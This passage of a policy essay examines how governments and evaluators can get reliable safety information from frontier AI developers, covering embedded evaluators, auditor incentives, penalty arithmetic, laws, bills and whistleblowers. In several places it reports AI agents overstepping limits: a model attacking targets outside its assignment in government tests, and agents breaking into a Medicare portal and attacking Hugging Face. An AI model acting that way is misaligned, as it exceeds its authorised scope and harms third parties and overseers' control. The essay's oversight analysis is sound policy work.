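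But the dismissals could reduce what employees tell evaluators even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, that two of the three link their dismissals to outside contacts, and that nobody has publicly explained which disclosures were allowed. Telling evaluators less is therefore the safe choice. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it.

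The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from outside evaluation altogether, but on November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Quotations in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the terms are narrower than Anthropic's.

Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also keep Apollo from publishing things employees mention in conversation, such as that a team cut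 a test short, because often no document records them.

METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models regulators know least about. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an evaluator.

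Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall well short, because the evaluators have no access to staff chat, can speak only to certain people, and do not check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety policies. All three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI describes them as a first phase, so it may still widen them.

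Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's summer pilot in at least one way, because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. In the pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring from July 21 to August 11. The researchers were escorted and worked on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

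### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

In all these arrangements the developer chooses who examines it. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such a choice can matter (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor, so an auditor that reported high pollution risked losing the client. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the existing system.

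For the other group, they made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audit, independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure known as back-checking. If the engineers repeat one reading in five, an auditor who fakes ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

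Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors had often made them up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that hadn't hired them. The same firms were evidently able to measure pollution properly when they had a financial incentive to, so incompetence can't explain the difference.

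Plants under the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, this would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. More honest reports would have reduced pollution less if the plants had expected nobody to act on them.

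Current AI arrangements have few of these features:

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random | Anthropic and METR agree to work together |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Donors fund METR; developers supply free model use |
| Back-checks on the auditor | Independent engineers repeat some measurements | None announced |
| Reward for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | None, apart from METR's reputation |

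METR depends least on developers for payment, since Anthropic does not pay it for its assessments. It is also better placed than a Gujarat auditor because it publishes under its own name and other researchers will notice if its conclusions are wrong. But Anthropic can still decide whether METR's staff keep their access, and OpenAI chose all four of its evaluators.

We cannot tell from the Gujarat experiment which change did the most good, because the researchers introduced most of them together. The experiment would also be hard to copy in full for frontier AI. Gujarat had many licensed auditors to choose from, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Assigning them by lottery might leave a biosecurity group studying automated AI research. The results would also be harder to verify. A second engineer can check a measurement of the particles in smoke, but two evaluators could disagree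 about whether a model would resist human control without either being wrong.

Back-checks would still be useful for much of what evaluators do. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests, or read the same records and record its conclusions before seeing the first team's. METR's November assessment would be a good place to start. If another group with the same access read the evidence that Anthropic redacted and reached similar conclusions, the public would have much better reason to believe METR's findings, even without seeing that evidence.

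## Which powers and funding make developers' information more reliable?

A second team that checks the first team's work also makes false reports harder to hide. Whether this deters a developer from lying depends on how much it gains when officials believe a false report and how much it loses when someone exposes one.

### How large must a penalty be?

Let V be what the developer gains from a false report that nobody catches, and L what it loses if somebody does. If the chance of detection is p, lying is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average. A developer that cares only about money will therefore report truthfully when

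p ≥ V/(V + L)

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $500 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing a model on schedule, but would lose that gain if caught. If the penalty is $1 million, regulators would have to catch 99.8% of such cases to deter it. If the penalty is 3% of an annual turnover of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion, catching about 29% would be enough.

These figures match the maximum penalties in two existing laws. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets civil penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

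Late changes to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The cut mattered less than its size suggests, because regulators in this example would have had to catch 98% of false reports even with a $10 million penalty.

Besides paying the fine, a company caught lying may lose customers and be sued by victims. If that cost the developer another $300 million, the detection rate needed in California would fall to about 62%. But this assumes that the developer loses its $500 million gain when caught. If the model has been on sale for months by then, the developer may keep the money. The penalty times the chance of detection must then be at least as large as the gain, which requires a detection rate of 42% with the European fine, while with California's fine even certain detection would not be enough.

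Penalties that grow with time are one way to raise L. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. If a false report stood for a year and every day counted, the penalty could reach $365 million. At that level, a detection rate of 58% would deter the lie in the original example. A daily penalty also gives a company that has already misreported something a reason to correct it quickly.

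Fines can't correct honest mistakes. SB 53 exempts false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. A careful team whose defensible testing choices produced a score for dangerous abilities that was too low has probably broken neither law. Someone else has to choose or repeat the tests to find that kind of error.

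### Laws already on the books

The European Commission has wider powers over developers' information than California or New York. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a provider of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, Article 92 allows it to request access to the model, including its source code, and to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider that refuses or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

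The ban on incomplete answers helps prevent selective disclosure. If the Commission asks for every test of a model's hacking ability and the developer ran ten, the developer can't legally send only the three with the most favorable results. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and it made its first binding requests that month. But developers still design and run most of the tests, so even a complete answer may contain only poor tests.

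California relies more on what companies choose to promise. SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking that framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. A promise of "appropriate" testing, for example, is much harder to break than a promise of 200 hours of testing.

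Late changes to the bill also reduced what the public and the state will learn. Legislators dropped the duty to publish risk assessments of internal models, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. For example, the final law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified on that ground, and neither would most near misses.

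From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require the largest developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which Ramzanali and Lenhart mention, will go further by requiring audits. But if the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did, the auditor has a reason to please it.

California has passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the rules for approving the auditors.

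An approved organisation may take money from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favourable assessment, but the auditor will still hope that the company hires it again next year. Each organisation must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding. These reports don't have to include what it found at any company, so officials could learn little from them about the models.

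The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct audits needed to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final rule is a weak protection, because the study of patent examiners suggests that people may be lenient towards a possible employer long before they negotiate with one. Anyone may report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

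The federal government has only a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the accord. A company that breaks it risks little beyond damage to its reputation, unless the broken promise also violates another law.

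### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would combine compulsory reports, private auditors and federal penalties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it. Large developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to undergo a yearly compliance audit and send the government the results.

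For the largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, the bill adds a permanent outside assessor, a federally licensed independent verification organisation that could see unredacted records at any time. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and a company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

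The secretary would have to explain each order in writing, justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one, and send it to Congress. Such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. These rules would probably have made the informal restrictions of June 2026 easier to judge.

The assessor's duty to report within 72 hours is the bill's best feature for a regulator that lacks information, because it doesn't leave disclosure to the developer. The weakness is that the developer hires the assessor, and an assessor that reports a client to the government may have trouble finding other clients. The bill partly addresses this by making the assessor's licence depend on a federal official and by having the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether assessors are independent of the industry. It would help more if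 the official also assigned assessors to companies.

The bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the version that Congress considers may be quite different. Trahan released a revised summary on November 19 under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the revision would also require disclosures and audits about AI systems that help build new ones, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain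 because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican is president.

Whether states can add duties affects how much officials learn. If only one national office may ask questions, a developer has to satisfy or mislead only that office. But answering separate questions from fifty states would be expensive, and many of the questions would overlap. The CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Requiring states to accept a common federal form, while letting them ask for more, would avoid much of the duplicate paperwork.

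The AI Kill Switch Act is another bill whose definitions could undermine its reporting duty. It would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so either limit might have excluded it.

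### Should the industry fund its own examiner?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed another design in July 2026. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for an American standards body under federal oversight, with funding that would "likely mostly come from industry". The body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, and would test those models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

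At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body would consult developers while designing its first tests. Later it would write its own "held-out" tests, which developers could not see in advance and so could not train their models to pass.

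Hassabis has a good reason for wanting industry money, because his proposed watchdog would need scientists whom AI companies pay very well and enough computing power to test many large models. He wanted it to be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), and Congress may not provide that kind of money so quickly. Sharing the cost also gives each company less influence over the watchdog. If five developers pay equal shares and one withdraws, the watchdog loses 20% of that income, whereas an auditor with a single client would lose all its income if that client left.

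Sharing the cost helps much less when all five object to the same thing, such as a test that would delay every new model by a month, because all their contributions are then at risk. The law can prevent this by making payment compulsory. American brokers who deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator on which Hassabis bases his plan, so they can't stop paying when they dislike a decision. AI companies apparently could stop paying during the plan's voluntary phase.

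FINRA's record is disputed. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that its board must have more public than industry members, though critics worry that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. FINRA also works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and enforces laws passed by Congress. Ramzanali and Lenhart think it functions only because of this support. They quote Better Markets, a financial reform advocacy group, which found "little evidence" that FINRA can police brokers adequately even with the SEC's support.

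TechTrenches' newsletter essay *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* reports that FINRA had operating revenue of $1.62 billion in 2024, of which its member firms paid about $959 million in regulatory fees. The law professor Andrew Tuch read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had punished only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called this a failure of self-regulation. We can't tell from the number of punishments alone how many bankers broke the rules, though so few looks bad for a period that includes a financial crisis. The number is also weak evidence of how FINRA treats ordinary brokers, who are most of its work.

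TechTrenches would replace the industry's money with public funds. It also objects that developers would help write the first tests and that Hassabis sets no date for independent ones. This is a serious problem, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model for them. But few people outside the companies know how to get the most out of a new model, so a testing body that refused all the companies' help might write tests that are too easy to pass. The body could ask developers which methods bring out a model's abilities and still keep the test questions secret.

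Nguyen and colleagues propose that only money from outside the industry should fund the people who define what counts as safe, because bias does the most damage there. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis.

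Nguyen and colleagues also want access to models that companies use only internally. This would fill a gap in Hassabis's essay, which ties review to a model's release. OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so the standards body might not have seen it. The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets only a maximum, so a developer that submitted its model two days before launch would have kept its promise.

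The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Hassabis's idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described it as an idea people had suggested.

### A public agency or competing private regulators

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart also argue for a new expert agency, but theirs would protect personal data and competition as well as enforce safety tests and transparency. They think laws aimed at a few AI companies will miss many of the problems, because those companies depend on data brokers, cloud services and app stores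 that Congress never properly regulated.

A public agency can legally require companies to hand over documents, and it doesn't need their approval to keep its budget. It can still depend on the companies it regulates, as the Federal Aviation Administration depended on Boeing's engineers. An agency overseeing AI would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and legislators who dislike its decisions could cut its funds. Congress could reduce the risk of cuts by charging developers a fee set by law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, so an agency can take industry money and remain under public control if companies can't refuse to pay.

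A company that asks for a strong agency may want something weaker. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers and that later leaked. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reports and let companies pay their own evaluators. Critics doubted that the government would ever meet the bill's conditions for blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. Drafts are open to negotiation, and the company may have thought that Congress would pass nothing stronger. Even so, officials who had relied on Amodei's public statements would have misjudged what Anthropic was asking for.

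In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the government's goals, and could hire experts at market salaries. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers that would have to hire a regulator.

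Developers may choose the most lenient private regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails to deliver the required results. This could work for frequent harms such as fraud, which officials can count, but it works badly for rare disasters. If a lax regulator allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a strict one 0.1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% under the lax regulator and 99% under the strict one. The government would usually see the same clean record from both. It would have to inspect the regulators' work as well as their results, which would require much of the expertise that the system was supposed to let it do without.

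Under Ball's proposal, developers could choose to submit to a licensed private regulator and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could attract companies that would fight a compulsory scheme. But a dishonest developer's potential losses include those from lawsuits, so the protection lowers L and makes lying more attractive. Legislators could reverse this effect by cancelling the protection whenever a company misleads its private regulator. California's SB 813 doesn't offer this protection. A court may consider the fact that a company was audited, but that doesn't decide the case.

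### What governments learn from their own tests

A government laboratory does not sell models or depend on keeping clients. It can also give the same test to several companies' models, and its staff may know from secret intelligence which attacks enemies are attempting.

The UK AI Security Institute's work on GPT-6 Astra shows what testing by a government body can add to a developer's own results. In OpenAI's evaluation, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did. In late September 2026, TNW reported that the Institute had tested a pre-launch version of Astra with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. In more than a quarter of the simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment unprompted. Sol attacked such targets much less often.

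The two tests therefore ranked the models in opposite order. They don't necessarily contradict each other, because the scenarios differed and the Institute counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Astra may also have changed before its release. But an official who read only OpenAI's result could have concluded that its training had solved the problem. The Institute's result suggests that the improvement may not extend to situations unlike those in OpenAI's test.

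OpenAI had to cooperate for this to happen, because the Institute relies on voluntary access. Nguyen and colleagues add that companies grant this access under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. The finding is good evidence that the Institute can publish uncomfortable results about a company it depends on. A better test will be whether the Institute gets the same access to OpenAI's next model.

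The European Commission can demand access to models under the AI Act, but it needs people who know how to test them. Having experienced government testers examine the models would combine the Commission's legal power with the testers' expertise.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who can compel disclosure | Who may publish | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public funds for the regulator; developers for their own tests | Developers; the Commission in its own evaluations | The Commission | Developers; the Commission, within confidentiality limits | The Commission |
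| California's SB 53 | Developers for their own tests | Developers | The state, for reports that the law lists | Developers; the state in anonymised summaries | Attorney general |
| White House accord | Developers | Developers and their auditors | Nobody | Developers | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers hire auditors and assessors | Developers and assessors, under federal rules | Federal officials and licensed assessors | Developers, with redactions | Federal and state officials |
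| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | The body, with developers' help at first | Nobody at first; later, developers must submit models | Not specified | Nobody at first; later, failure blocks US sales |
| Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | Developers | Private regulators | Private regulators, under their licences | Depends on the licence | Private regulators and the government |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The Institute | Nobody | The Institute, within its agreements | Nobody |

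Control over publication is the least settled of these powers. The designs that give an outsider the deepest access also allow the most redactions, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that redactions can remove much of an argument. Confidential evidence is less of a problem if a public body can read the unredacted version, because it can then act on findings that must stay confidential.

### Employees who speak up

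Regulators still need to know which documents to demand, and a developer's staff can tell them. An employee who saw a team delete a bad test result can tell officials about the deletion, which neither the company's report nor a new test of the model would reveal.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that under SB 53, employees can report violations of the law, or dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to regulators or their employer. According to Morrison Foerster, developers must give internal whistleblowers monthly updates on the investigation and, every year, notify employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents of their rights. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

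Such protection can deter false reports by raising the chance of detection. If 20 employees know that a report is false and each has an independent 5% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. In the earlier example, that is more than enough to deter a false report if the fine is $1.2 billion, but far too low if the fine is $1 million. With the larger fine, seven employees would be enough, since the chance that at least one discloses it is 30%. A company can respond by telling fewer people, and if only three know, the chance falls to 14%. Employees' decisions also aren't independent, because one public dismissal can frighten all of them.

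Legislators removed contractors from California's whistleblower protections before SB 53 passed, although contractors do some of the testing and labelling at AI companies and are well placed to notice problems. The law protects employees' reports to a regulator or their employer, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. The researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to their contacts with outside safety organisations, but it is unknown whether they had shared anything improper. A law could protect staff who report to licensed evaluators and specify what they may not share, such as model weights.

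Congress has not settled whether to protect whistleblowers in the rest of the country. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the summary of the bill as introduced lists none. Obernolte has sponsored a separate bill on whistleblowers.

Protection from dismissal may not persuade someone to report a problem if she could lose valuable shares and a career in a small industry. The SEC addresses this by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Ten percent of a $1.2 billion fine would be $120 million, but the same share of SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation would be $100,000, much less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Large rewards could also attract false or exaggerated claims, and a disgruntled employee may have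 other motives for making them. Officials should therefore treat a tip as a reason to demand the original test logs, and base any penalty on what the logs contain.
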